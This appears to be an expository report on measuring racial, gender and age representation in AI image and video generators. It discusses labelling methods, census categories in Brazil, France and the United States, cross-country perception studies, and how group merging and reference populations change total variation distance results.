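Video generators show similar patterns to image generators. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), an early case study of OpenAI's Sora, found that it often linked men and women with stereotypical jobs and behaviour. *VABench* (2025), a set of tests for generators that produce video with sound, reports that Google's Veo 3 mostly showed people who looked White, while ByteDance's Seedance tended to show people who looked Asian. The paper suggests that the companies' training data may reflect where they are based. This observation comes from looking through samples, so it suggests a difference but doesn't show how large it is.

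To measure representational bias in generated videos, auditors have to decide which parts of each video to label. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (*From Preferences to Prejudice*, 2025) took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, because their labels became much less stable with fewer. Three vision-language models labelled the gender and ethnicity in every frame. The researchers took each model's most common label across the frames, then combined the three models' labels. They used three models because single models often gave unstable labels or reported features that weren't there.

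A majority vote over frames hides changes within a video. A figure who looks like a man in nine frames and a woman in seven gets the same label as one who looks like a man in all 16. Cai and colleagues also had the models choose between "man" and "woman", with no "unclear" option for a frame that showed only someone's back. The 16 frames aren't like 16 annotators, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Auditors could publish the final label along with how often the label changes within the video.

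Labels can be stable even when a generator is biased. Cai and colleagues found that training a video generator to match people's preferences made its characters' gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, but also made stereotyped portrayals more persistent. The labels would look more reliable after this training even if the mix of people became more skewed.

*FAIRT2V* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that single frames of a video are not enough, because people can leave a scene and come back, and others may appear briefly in the background. The researchers had Gemini analyse whole videos and then asked people to verify its labels. In 100 videos per occupation from the generator Open-Sora, they found that CEOs and doctors were mostly men, and nurses and teachers mostly women. Verification works best if people record their own label before they see the software's, because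 they may otherwise defer to it.

An auditor who labels a whole video must still decide whom to count. A ten-second clip might show one female lawyer for eight seconds and three male lawyers together for two. Women would then make up 25% of the people and 57% of their combined screen time, or 100% if the auditor counted only the main character. The main tests in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* don't require this choice because they measure associations instead of counting people.

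Viewers of generated video can also judge people by sound and movement. If annotators can't decide from a still frame whether a lawyer is White or Latino, a Mexican accent might settle it for most of them. A voice or a way of walking could also change the gender they perceive. Software that labels separate frames can't use these clues, so its labels may differ from what viewers perceive. It could also miss bias in the sound itself, such as when a generator gives foreign accents only to taxi drivers.

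Auditors could measure how much these clues matter by having three groups of annotators label the same sample of clips. One group would see still frames, another would watch the video without sound, and the third would watch it with sound. If the groups give nearly the same labels, still frames are enough for that generator. If they don't, the labels from the video with sound are closest to what viewers perceive, and auditors shouldn't compare them directly with labels from still images.

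## Whether one list of groups works in every country

Most of these audits use US lists of demographic groups, but people all over the world use the same generators. A US list may leave out groups that matter in another country, such as castes in India, and adding groups can fix that. But even when the groups are suitable, people in different countries may put the same face into different ones, which adding groups can't fix.

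### What national censuses ask

The national census is the obvious source for a local list. Of 138 census forms from 1995 to 2004, 87 (63%) asked about ethnicity, race, ancestry or another kind of shared origin. These questions were most common in the Americas and Oceania and least common in Europe and Africa, although the African figure is uncertain because the collection covered fewer than half of African countries. The table shows the four most common terms, and some forms used more than one.

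| Term | Forms | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 49 | Every region |
| Nationality, in the sense of origin | 20 | Mostly Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union |
| Indigenous group or tribe | 13 | The Americas, Africa and Oceania |
| Race | 13 | Mostly North America and the Caribbean |

The word "race" appeared on 13 forms, fewer than one in ten, and on none in Europe or Asia. Eleven of the 13 came from former slave societies in the Americas or their territories.

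The answer options varied just as much. Thirty-two forms had a fixed list, 28 had a list with space to write in another group, and 27 had only a blank space. Romania listed Romanian, Hungarian, Roma, German and "other". Guatemala listed 22 indigenous groups and two other groups. Singapore's 13 options included the Chinese dialect groups Hokkien, Teochew and Cantonese.

Many of these groups would not work as labels for generated faces. An annotator can't tell from a portrait whether someone is Romanian or Hungarian, or whether their family speaks Hokkien or Teochew. Auditors can still name such groups in prompts and study how the generator depicts them, as researchers have done with caste, but they can't count how often the groups appear when prompts don't name them.

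Some censuses list no groups. A wider count from the same period covered 151 countries. It included questions about language, and used population registers where a country had no ordinary census. In that count, only just over a third of European and Asian countries, and about a fifth of African ones, named any ethnic group on their forms. Both counts are over 20 years old, and some countries, including the United States, have since changed their categories.

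### Brazil's colour categories

Brazil's official categories describe appearance, so they suit generated faces better than most official categories do. The census asks for a person's "color or race" and offers five answers: *branca* (white), *parda* (brown), *preta* (black), *amarela* (yellow, for people of Asian descent) and *indígena* (indigenous). In the 2000 census, 54% of people chose white, 39% brown and 6% black. By 2022, the shares were about 44%, 45% and 10%.

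In the United States, people have traditionally counted anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. In Brazil, a person with Black ancestors can be white, because the categories refer mainly to skin, hair and facial features. Education, wealth and social setting can also affect which category people use. Racial categories are similarly ambiguous elsewhere in Latin America. *Black, White, or Mixed Race?* (2014) links this ambiguity to the region's general lack of institutional systems for classifying race, which lets people move between categories.

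Many Brazilians don't use the official words to describe themselves. Bailey and Telles (2006), in *Multiracial versus Collective Black Categories*, analysed a 1995 survey of 5,014 people in Brazilian towns and cities. Interviewers asked people to describe their colour in their own words, then to choose from the census categories. The table shows how people who chose each of the three main census categories had answered the open question.

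| Answer in their own words | Chose white from the census list | Chose brown | Chose black |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Branco* (white) | 73.5% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| *Moreno* | 13.3% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| *Moreno claro* (light moreno) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| *Pardo* (brown) | 0.4% | 18.8% | 2.4% |
| *Preto* (black) | 0.1% | 2.1% | 29.7% |
| *Negro* | 0.0% | 1.7% | 18.0% |
| Other | 4.9% | 6.2% | 9.1% |

In Brazil, "moreno" was the second most common answer overall, at 31.3%, while only 6.4% of people called themselves "pardo". "Moreno" can describe a light-skinned person with dark hair, a person of mixed race or a dark-skinned person. Some researchers wanted to add it to the census because they considered it a civil right to choose one's own description. The word appeals to people partly because it plays down racial differences and suggests a shared Brazilian identity.

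Black activists, other academics and parts of the government wanted a single category, "negro", for everyone of visible African descent. They argued that brown and black Brazilians face similar disadvantages compared with white Brazilians, and that separate categories hide this inequality. But few people used the word this broadly in 1995. Of those who called themselves "negro", 82% chose black from the census list and 18% chose brown.

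The choice of word also varied with education, age and place. People who had finished secondary school had a third of the odds of choosing "moreno" over an official term compared with those who hadn't finished primary school, but 1.8 times the odds of choosing "negro". Younger people were more likely to use either word. "Moreno" was also more popular in places with fewer white residents. Bailey and Telles report that the odds of choosing it were 615 times higher in a place like Bahia, where 25% of people were white, than in one like São Paulo, where 70% were. The figure of 615 is almost certainly a mistake, because their graph implies that the odds were only about twice as high.

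The argument for "moreno" is weaker for an audit than for a census, because a generated person has no right to choose how they are described. The argument for "negro" applies better to an audit, since discrimination depends on how other people classify someone. Auditors can accommodate both the official list and the activists' proposal by recording brown and black separately and adding the two together when they want the combined share.

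Brazil may also offer a better reference distribution than most countries. Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer (2026), in *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, combined three measures for 330,000 Brazilian workers between 2003 and 2015: the race their employer recorded, the race they reported themselves, and their skin tone, which software measured from photographs. They argue that racial classification at work is a product of perception. If employers' records give reliable shares for each occupation, auditors could compare the perceived race of generated lawyers with that of real ones. This would reduce the mismatch between perception and self-identification but not remove it, because employers know their workers' names, accents and backgrounds as well as their faces.

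### What an auditor could use in France

France leaves ethnic categories out of its census in the name of national unity. Supporters of ethnic statistics say the country can't find and fight discrimination without them. Opponents fear that official categories would divide people and stigmatize some groups. In 2007, France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination could use objective facts about people, such as where they were born, but could not rely on race or ethnic origin.

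These limits concern information about real people, so they probably don't prevent anyone from labelling the apparent race of a generated lawyer, but they do affect other parts of an audit. Recording annotators' race to see whether it influences their labels, for example, would mean collecting information that French law restricts. France also has no official figure for the share of its lawyers who are Black, so the auditor has nothing to compare the labels with.

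Birthplace is a poor substitute for race. A count of immigrant lawyers in France would include a White lawyer born in Belgium but not a Black lawyer born in Martinique, which is part of France. An auditor would therefore learn very little by comparing the share of generated lawyers who look Black with the share of real lawyers born abroad.

Comparing prompts with each other would be more useful. If 5% of the people generated for "a lawyer in France" look Black, compared with 40% for "a cleaner in France", the auditor can report the difference without population figures. This method can't show whether Black people are too rare overall, because a generator that showed none in either job would also produce no difference between the prompts.

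Auditors could also compare generated images with television. France's broadcasting regulator publishes counts of how many people on television appear to be non-White. These counts record perceived race, as an audit does, and they show that French institutions can use such labels for images. The comparison could show whether a generator's images are more or less racially varied than what French viewers already see on television. Television's own mix of people may be biased, so it isn't a neutral standard.

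### The same faces in Brazil and the United States

Even a list of suitable groups can give different results in two countries. *To Be or Not to Be (Black or Multiracial or White)* (Chen, de Paula Couto and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments on how Brazilians and Americans classify people.

In the first experiment, participants saw pictures of multiracial children and read that the parents were both Black, both White, or one of each. This information affected the Americans' answers but not the Brazilians', who went by the child's appearance. The result matters less for generated faces, which don't have parents, unless the prompt or a caption describes a family.

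In the second experiment, which is closer to an audit, participants classified portraits as Black, multiracial or White with no information about the person's family. Skin ranged from very dark to very light, and facial features from typically African to typically European. Skin tone influenced Brazilians more than Americans, while other facial features influenced Americans more. A generated face with dark skin and a narrow nose could therefore get different labels in the two countries, even with the same three categories.

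The third experiment tested whether reading about a challenge to the racial hierarchy changed people's answers. Some participants read about social advantages for White people, and others about a major change in favour of Black people. *Black, white or multicultural* (2017), the University of Utah's account of the work, reports that Americans who generally supported social hierarchies classified more faces as Black when they felt the hierarchy was under threat, but Brazilians with similar views did not. If political news has the same effect outside the laboratory, an American audit could find more Black faces one year than the next even if the generator hadn't changed.

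In a separate experiment, Brazilians, like Americans, saw faces with typically Black features as darker than equally bright faces with typically White ones. Brazilians also saw a face as darker when they heard it with an accent they associated with low social status. Brazilians and Americans may therefore differ mainly in how they turn what they see into a category. The results also suggest that Brazilians don't judge skin tone independently of other features.

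### The same faces in Japan, Sweden and the United States

For *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed 24 photographs to students in Japan, Sweden and the United States and analysed the answers of 80 students. The photographs came from an American collection, and the people in them had identified themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White. Students saw each face for five seconds, rated its skin tone from memory, then saw it again and chose one category from Asian, Black, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Mixed and White. The table shows how often their choice matched the person's own identity.

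| Students in | Asian faces | Black faces | Latino faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (22 students) | 87% | 55% | 33% | 96% |
| Sweden (37) | 93% | 78% | 47% | 97% |
| United States (21) | 92% | 81% | 52% | 93% |

The three groups of students mostly agreed about Asian and White faces, but not about Black ones. American students labelled about 81% of the Black faces in these photographs Black, while Japanese students labelled about 55% of them Black and 22.5% Latino. If generated people looked like the people in these photographs, an auditor who used Japanese annotators would report about a third fewer Black people than one who used American annotators.

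Students in all three countries often labelled Latino faces Middle Eastern or Mixed, and the Middle Eastern label was most common in Sweden. Osanami Törngren and colleagues point out that people from the Middle East and North Africa are a prominent minority in Sweden, as Brazilians are in Japan. Students may therefore have matched unfamiliar faces to minorities they knew. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. One test would be to compare students who know many people from these minorities with students who know few.

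The published shares of Latino faces that Swedish students labelled Latinx, Middle Eastern and Mixed add up to 105%, so at least one share is wrong or uses a different base. The five-point difference between Swedish and American students on Latino faces could easily be chance in samples this small, but the 26-point difference between Japanese and American students on Black faces is much harder to attribute to chance.

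The choice of photographs also made agreement more likely, especially among Americans. The researchers picked faces of people whose self-identified race matched the ratings in the American collection, and left out faces that raters had found untypical of their group. Generators can also produce less typical faces, which would probably cause more disagreement.

Using skin tone instead of race wouldn't necessarily avoid these differences. Students in the three countries also gave significantly different skin tone ratings to the Asian, Black and Latino faces. Swedish students reportedly saw these faces as lighter, but the paper defines the scale in opposite ways in two places, so the direction is uncertain. The students also rated the faces from memory. Annotators with some training who can see the face and the colour swatches together might agree more closely.

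### Who counts as Asian

"Asian" appears on nearly every list that auditors use, but people disagree about whom it includes. Goh and McCue (2021) studied this in the United States and the United Kingdom in *Perceived prototypicality of Asian subgroups*. Americans mostly thought of East Asians and not South Asians, while Britons were more likely to include South Asians, according to *Diversity Overlooked*, an article from Goh's university, Colby College.

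This could mislead an auditor. In an invented example, generator A shows a much larger share of East Asian people than the country has, while generator B matches the country's population exactly.

| | White | South Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Generator A | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Generator B | 80% | 16% | 4% |

If annotators label both groups "Asian", each generator shows 20% Asian people and seems to match the population. The audit misses that South Asians' share of A's images is only a quarter of their share of the population. If annotators instead label half of the South Asian faces "Other", the Asian share falls to 18% for A and 12% for B, so B looks worse than A even though B copies the population.

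*Who is 'Asian'?*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, found that the categories offered strongly affect who gets counted as Asian. In tests with 139 people, some participants sorted faces as Asian or not Asian, while others could choose East Asian, Southeast Asian, South Asian or Central Asian. Participants with the detailed options recognised a much wider range of people as Asian. For the faces least often called Asian when there were only two choices, the share of participants who placed them in an Asian group rose by up to 46 percentage points.

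For the thesis, the researcher also produced 40 images with image generators, using prompts with different reminders about diversity, and 191 participants categorised the images. The generators mostly depicted East Asian people, though the platforms differed substantially. The reminders made no significant difference.

This is reasonable evidence of an East Asian default, but weaker evidence that reminders don't work. With 191 participants, it is fairly clear how people see each image, but there were only 40 images to divide between platforms and prompts. If 18 of 20 images showed East Asian people without a reminder and 13 of 20 did with one, the change would be large, but a standard test wouldn't find it significant. The thesis suggests that patterns in the training data are too deeply embedded for prompts to override. But an instruction to avoid stereotypes changed the people in Sora's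 videos in the VEAT tests, so the effect may depend on the generator and the wording.

Researchers also use the broad label "Asian". The thesis reviewed 408 studies from eight psychology journals, and 91 of them mentioned Asian participants. Of these, 89% used only the word "Asian", and nearly 59% didn't make clear whether participants had identified themselves or researchers had assigned the label. In another part of the thesis, 336 people rated different ways of asking about identity. They rated umbrella terms the least accurate and preferred formats that let people choose labels to describe themselves.

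### Generators from different countries

The population a model shows by default may also depend on where its developer is based. *VABench* reports that Google's Veo 3 mostly shows White people and ByteDance's Seedance tends to show Asian people, which fits this idea. The researchers, all at Chinese institutions, noticed the pattern while inspecting videos they had made to test sound and picture quality. They published screenshots but no counts, and they didn't describe any rules for labelling the people.

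The benchmark's prompts weren't neutral about place. One describes a milkman leaving glass bottles on a doorstep, which might suggest a British or American street. Both generators received the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain a difference between them, but they could affect its size. The label "Asian appearances" is also too vague to show whether Seedance ever depicts South Asian people by default.

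Auditors could test whether the defaults differ by running prompts such as "a person" several hundred times on each generator, in English and Chinese, and having annotators in both countries label the results. If each generator's default stayed the same in both languages, the language of the prompt would be a less likely cause than the training data, which the researchers suspect, or later tuning. Auditors would need information from the companies to tell which of those two was responsible.

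### A universal list, national lists or a detailed list

A universal list, such as FairFace's seven groups, lets auditors use the same software and the same table everywhere. The study of students in three countries suggests that this could work for faces that Americans consider typically White or Asian. A universal list works less well for Black and Latino faces, and the results would not show the disagreement between countries because the software applies one country's labelling habits everywhere. United Nations guidance from 1998 recommends no international criteria for ethnic groups because the relevant groups vary so much between countries.

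National lists fit local viewers, laws and statistics better than a single shared list does. An auditor in Brazil can compare the shares of brown (*pardo*) and black faces with the census, which the American list doesn't allow. But national lists make it hard to compare countries. If a generator shows 40% *pardo* people for prompts about Brazil and 40% Latino people for prompts about the United States, the two figures measure different things. France has no official list, and many countries' lists include groups that annotators can't identify from a face.

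Auditors can merge a detailed list to match a broader one only when each detailed group fits entirely inside one broader group. For example, annotators could label South Asian and East Asian people separately, and auditors could add the two together to match a census that counts only "Asian". But "Latino" doesn't fit inside any single Brazilian colour category, because a Latino person can be white, brown or black. "Moreno" has the same problem. Of the people who used it in the 1995 survey, 24% chose white from the census list, 60% chose brown and 16% chose black.

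Merging also changes what the audit measures. The University of Washington results imply that many people who would label a face "South Asian" wouldn't call it "Asian" if that were the only option. The merged share may be closer to a census count, because a census that defines "Asian" broadly includes South Asians whether or not other people think of them as Asian. Asking viewers the broader question directly better measures whom they think of as Asian. Auditors who merge groups should therefore not present the merged share as the share of faces viewers would have labeled "Asian".

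For an audit of one country, the best choice on current evidence is the national list, if its groups are visible, with local annotators and more detailed subgroups where they fit within the official groups. For comparisons between countries, a detailed list is more promising than a short universal one because auditors can at least see which groups make up each total. Both approaches still need annotators from each country, because annotators in the experiments differed even when they all had the same options.

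Researchers could settle much of this by showing the same 100 generated faces to people in, for example, Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each country, they would randomly assign 20 people to each of the universal, national and detailed lists. That would produce 36,000 labels, not many more than Feliciano's students provided for the dating photographs. Before seeing any list, participants could describe a few other faces in their own words, which would show whether their assigned list left out groups they normally use.

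The researchers would then merge the detailed labels into each country's national groups and compare the shares with those from people who used the national list. If the shares differed by only two or three percentage points in every country, auditors could use the detailed list everywhere and merge it as needed. Larger differences would favour national lists. The faces should also include one batch from prompts for South Asian people and another from prompts for East Asian people, to check that labels from each list can be used to detect an obvious difference between the batches.

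The experiment would also show how much of the disagreement comes from the annotators. If annotators in different countries still labeled the same faces differently when using the detailed list, no merging rule could produce a single worldwide result. Auditors would have to publish the shares separately for each country's annotators.

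## How the list of groups and the reference population change the result

Even if annotators in every country gave the same labels to the same 100 images, auditors could report different results depending on which groups they merged and which population they used for comparison. The invented example below has five groups.

| Group | Images | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 57% | −7 points |
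| Middle Eastern | 20% | 3% | +17 points |
| Black | 10% | 12% | −2 points |
| Asian | 15% | 7% | +8 points |
| Latino | 5% | 21% | −16 points |

The absolute differences add up to 50 points, so the TVD is 0.25. The generator underrepresents White people by 7 points.

If the auditor counts Middle Eastern people as White in both columns, the images become 70% White and the reference population 60%. The TVD falls to 0.18, and the generator now overrepresents White people by 10 percentage points, even though the images and the people in the reference population are the same.

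### Why merging groups never raises the TVD

Let a be one group's image share minus its reference share, and let b be the same difference for another group. The two groups add |a| + |b| to the sum in the TVD formula when they are listed separately, and |a + b| when they are merged. Because |a + b| is never larger than |a| + |b|, each merger lowers the TVD or leaves it the same.

Merging two groups changes the total variation distance (TVD) only if one is overrepresented in the images and the other is underrepresented, relative to the reference population. The TVD then falls by the smaller of the two groups' differences from their reference shares. For White and Middle Eastern people, the smaller difference is 7 percentage points, so merging them lowers the TVD by 0.07.

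Merging groups can hide almost all of a generator's bias. If the auditor combines Middle Eastern and Latino people as "Others", that group makes up 25% of the images and 24% of the reference population, and the TVD drops to 0.09. But Middle Eastern people's share of the images is nearly seven times their share of the reference population, while Latino people's share is only about a quarter of their share of that population.

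Splitting a group has the opposite effect, so audits with longer lists tend to report larger distances. Random variation also adds more to the distance when the list is longer. If a generator's long-run shares matched the reference exactly, batches of 100 images would have an average TVD of about 0.07 with these five groups, but 0.04 with two groups, White people and everyone else. A TVD of 0.30 on a seven-group list therefore isn't necessarily worse than 0.25 on a four-group list.

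The rule holds only if the auditor merges the same groups in the images and the reference. If the labels keep Middle Eastern people separate but the reference counts them as White, the TVD rises to 0.28, and the generator seems to show 10 points too few White people. This mistake is easy to make because FairFace has a Middle Eastern category and the 2020 US census doesn't.

### Middle Eastern people in US statistics

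Until 2024, US federal standards counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), which sets racial categories for all federal agencies, now gives them a separate category. The other six minimum categories are White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander.

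The directive also replaces two questions with one. The 2020 census asked people whether they were Hispanic or Latino, then asked their race. More than 23 million people, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. The new question asks for "race and/or ethnicity" and lets people select every category that applies, so selecting only Hispanic or Latino is a complete answer.

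Much of the evidence for these changes came from the Census Bureau's 2015 National Content Test, which tried different questions in a sample of 1.2 million homes and included about 75,000 follow-up interviews. The combined question sharply reduced the number of Latino people counted as "Some Other Race".

Some people worried that the combined question would also undercount Afro-Latino people, who might select only "Hispanic or Latino". The test found no significant difference in their numbers. But in a separate set of interviews with people who had selected both Latino and Black during recruitment, about half selected only Latino on the combined question. The wording could therefore affect the Black population share that auditors use as a reference.

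The new category doesn't settle who counts as Middle Eastern either. The table shows how people from three groups answered in the 2015 test. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because people could give several answers.

| Group | Without a Middle Eastern category | With a Middle Eastern category |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 90.8% White | 79.0% White, 12.6% Middle Eastern |
| Somali | 96.2% Black | 94.2% Black, 0.0% Middle Eastern |
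| Sudanese | 98.4% Black | 87.2% Black, 8.0% Middle Eastern |

An annotator might label an Armenian-looking face Middle Eastern, although most Armenians in the test chose White. An audit and its reference data can therefore use the same category names but put similar people in different categories.

The Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies until March 2029 to adopt the new standards, then extended the deadline by six months. During the changeover, some agencies will count Middle Eastern people separately in their figures and others will still count them as White, so auditors need to check which standard their reference data follows.

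### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

The 2030 census may not include the new question, because in September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* proposed removing race and ethnicity from the form. The Bureau argues that the Constitution requires a census only to divide House seats among the states, and that this count "should be colorblind" apart from an element of allegiance.

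*Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Bureau also says a shorter form could encourage more people to respond. The Bureau could instead take demographic information from existing government records. Civil rights advocates object that this would give the government more power to decide people's race and would make the data less accurate. The Bureau hasn't explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking people, or whether records would replace people's own answers.

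The proposal isn't final. The Bureau extended the public comment deadline from October 13 to November 2, and people submitted 149,928 comments, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). In an outside analysis of 52,424 comments published by mid-October, 86% opposed the overall proposal, although commenters aren't a representative sample of the public. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) says legal challenges are likely. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions by April 1, 2028.

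Auditors would still have other sources. The Census Bureau could continue to collect data on race through the American Community Survey, which it sends to a sample of households every year. Other federal surveys could also continue to collect it, including the monthly Current Population Survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its figures on who does which job.

However, these surveys would be harder to check if the census dropped its race question. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports that Paul Starr, an editor of *The American Prospect*, warns that most government and private surveys use census race data as a benchmark. If a survey reaches too few Latino people, researchers can compare its sample with the census and correct the shares. Without new census figures on race, they would have to rely on increasingly old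 ones or on government records.

Survey samples are also too small for some purposes. Part of the Virginia audit uses surname figures from the full census count, and a survey could not replace those figures because it would reach too few people with most surnames.

Another source of occupational data may disappear. In 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that large employers report the demographics of their workforces (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports cover roughly 50 million workers. Auditors could lose a useful reference for executives, but they would lose less for lawyers because the reports use broad job categories.

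### Self-identified references and perceived labels

The directive lists four ways to record someone's race: the person reports it, someone who knows them answers for them, an agency looks it up in existing records, or an observer judges it by eye. The directive names self-reporting as the preferred method wherever possible. With generated images, only an observer's judgement is available.

Some members of the public told the Office of Management and Budget that observers' judgements of people's race can help in studying discrimination based on perceived race. By the same reasoning, the best reference for an audit would be the group shares that annotators would record if they looked at the real population.

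In the invented example, suppose annotators would label 5 of the 21 Latino people in the reference as White, 3 of the 57 White people as Middle Eastern, and 1 of the 3 Middle Eastern people as White. The perceived reference would then be 60% White, 5% Middle Eastern, 12% Black, 7% Asian and 16% Latino. With this reference, the TVD falls from 0.25 to 0.23, but the shortage of White people grows from 7 percentage points to 10.

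Auditors could create such a reference by having the same annotators label photographs of a random sample of the population. Collecting the photographs would be the hard part, since people who post pictures online aren't a random sample.

If the 2030 census relied on government records, the mismatch would become harder to describe, because the reference would mix self-identified and perceived race in unknown proportions. Some records contain people's own answers, while others contain the judgement of an official or a relative.

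Annotators usually give each face one label, but people can select several groups when they describe themselves. Agencies publishing these answers can count a person in every group selected, list common combinations separately, or put everyone with several answers into one multiracial group. With the first method, the shares add up to more than 100%, so auditors can't use them directly in the TVD formula.

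Suppose that 5 of the 100 people in the invented reference selected both White and Latino, and 3 selected both White and Black. The original reference counted the first 5 as Latino and the other 3 as Black. Counting the 5 as Latino follows the usual practice in civil rights reporting, which has counted anyone who selects Latino as Latino, whatever their race. The table shows the results under other counting rules.

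| The eight people count as | White difference | Black difference | Latino difference | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino or Black | −7 | −2 | −16 | 0.25 |
| Multiracial | −7 | +1 | −11 | 0.26 |
| White | −15 | +1 | −11 | 0.26 |

The TVD hardly changes, but Black people go from underrepresented to overrepresented. Under the multiracial rule, the generator also appears to show no multiracial people, because annotators had no such label. Adding one would help only partly, since observers saw most of the Black and Latino daters in Feliciano's study as Black only.

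The number of people who select several groups also depends on how the government asks. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. Contreras notes that, according to the Census Bureau, better questions and changes in how it processed the answers explain a substantial part of the rise. The federal working group wanted to add the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group", but in later tests it made people noticeably less likely to select several. An auditor who compared the same images with the 2010 and 2020 censuses could therefore find a change in bias that came partly from changes in how the census asked about race and processed the answers.

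### Eight generators compared with the world

Wei and colleagues tested four image generators from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They compared the results for prompts such as "a person" with the world's population, because those prompts don't mention a country. For gender and age, they used the United Nations' 2024 figures. There are no worldwide statistics on race, so they assigned most countries to one racial group each, based on region.

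| Group | Where its population comes from |
|---|---|
| White | Europe and Northern America |
| Black | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| Asian | East and Southeast Asia |
| Others | India, Latin America, the Caribbean and the remaining regions |

For countries with several large racial groups, such as the United States and Canada, the estimate uses national census figures instead. By this method, the world is about 11% White and 17% Black.

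The regions don't match how people would label faces. Jamaicans and Haitians count as "Others" in this reference, although the US directive lists both as examples of Black people. White Brazilians also appear to count as "Others", and moving them to the White group would raise its share of the world's population by about one percentage point. Errors of this size matter little for the largest differences between the generated images and the reference. Three generators (Proteus, SANA and Kolors) showed more than 80% White people, and no reasonable way of assigning countries would bring the White share of the world's population close to that.

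Proteus had the highest TVD for race, at 0.81, and the other seven ranged from 0.23 to 0.74. The table shows results for the neutral prompt, and "young" means under 40.

| Generator | Developer | Women | Black people | Young Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | Western | 36.0% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | Western | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 17.2% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
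| SANA 1.5 | Western | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 12.7% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47.2% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| World estimate | | 49.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% |

The last column shows why separate counts of race, gender and age can miss bias. A table of race alone merges Black men and women of all ages, so its TVD can't be higher than that of a table listing every combination. If the three traits were independent, Stable Diffusion's shares of young people, women and Black people would give about 23 young Black women per 1,000 images, but it produced only 6. FLUX and Qwen also produced fewer than their shares implied, but only by about six and four images, which could be chance.

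Wan2.1 looks good or bad depending on the comparison. It was the only generator to show a larger share of young Black women than the world estimate, but that share, 6.4%, was well below the 9.3% expected from its own shares of young, female and Black people.

The world estimate of 5.3% is probably too low. Wei and colleagues multiplied the world's shares of young people, women and Black people, which assumes every racial group has the same age mix. The population of sub-Saharan Africa is much younger than average, so the real share of young Black women is higher, and most of the generators fall even further short of it.

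Their race results also depend on their use of four groups. They first treated Latino and Indian as separate categories, but merged them because FairFace often misclassified them. They then asked 19 people to label 300 generated faces, counting the race in the prompt as correct. The participants correctly labelled 89% to 97% of the White, Black and Asian faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and labelled Latino faces as Latino and as Middle Eastern almost equally often.

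Small samples are a good reason not to trust separate figures for the merged groups. Under the US directive, agencies that combine categories because of small samples should name the combined groups instead of calling them "other". Auditors could do the same, so that readers can see which groups the total might hide.

### What a regional reference changes

Wei and colleagues then compared the Western generators with the populations of the United States and Europe, and the Chinese ones with the population of China. This changed some findings a lot. FLUX and SANA were closer to the regional population than to the world's, because the United States and Europe have a much larger White share. About 90% of the people Hunyuan showed were Asian, which is far from the world's share but close to China's. The other Chinese generators showed a smaller share of Asian people than China's population has.

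All eight generators overrepresented people aged 20 to 39 relative to either reference population. The findings on gender also stayed the same, because women make up about half the population in all these places. For neutral prompts, the choice of reference therefore matters much more for race than for gender.

The study also provides better evidence than *VABench* on whether a developer's country determines whom its generator shows. Apart from Hunyuan, the Chinese generators mostly showed too many White people, as the Western ones did. Prompting in Chinese didn't fix this, and Hunyuan, Qwen and Wan2.1 showed a higher share of White people when prompted in Chinese than in English. Women made up 46.2% of the people Kolors showed when prompted in English but 0.3% when prompted in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt was also gender-neutral.

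Wei and colleagues' results for individual generators support this conclusion better than their comparison of group averages does. Both the Western and the Chinese groups include some generators that showed mostly men, some that showed mostly women, and some that showed almost no Black people. The two group averages, each taken over four generators, differed far less than individual generators within a group did. But averaging tends to cancel out individual differences, so the averages could be close even if most Western generators differed from most Chinese ones.

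### Choosing a reference

The table compares the invented images with four references. The occupational reference, also invented, is 78% White, 2% Middle Eastern, 5% Black, 6% Asian and 9% Latino, and assumes that the images came from the prompt "a lawyer". The worldwide row uses Wei and colleagues' estimates for White and Black people and merges everyone else into one group, so the TVD with all groups kept separate would be at least as high as the one shown.

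| Reference | White difference | Black difference | Latino difference | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | −7 | −2 | −16 | 0.25 |
| Occupational | −28 | +5 | −4 | 0.32 |
| Worldwide | +39 | −7 | not available | at least 0.39 |
| Equal shares | +30 | −10 | −15 | 0.30 |

The generator shows too few Latino people by all three references that list them, but whether it shows too many White people depends on which of the three the auditor chooses.

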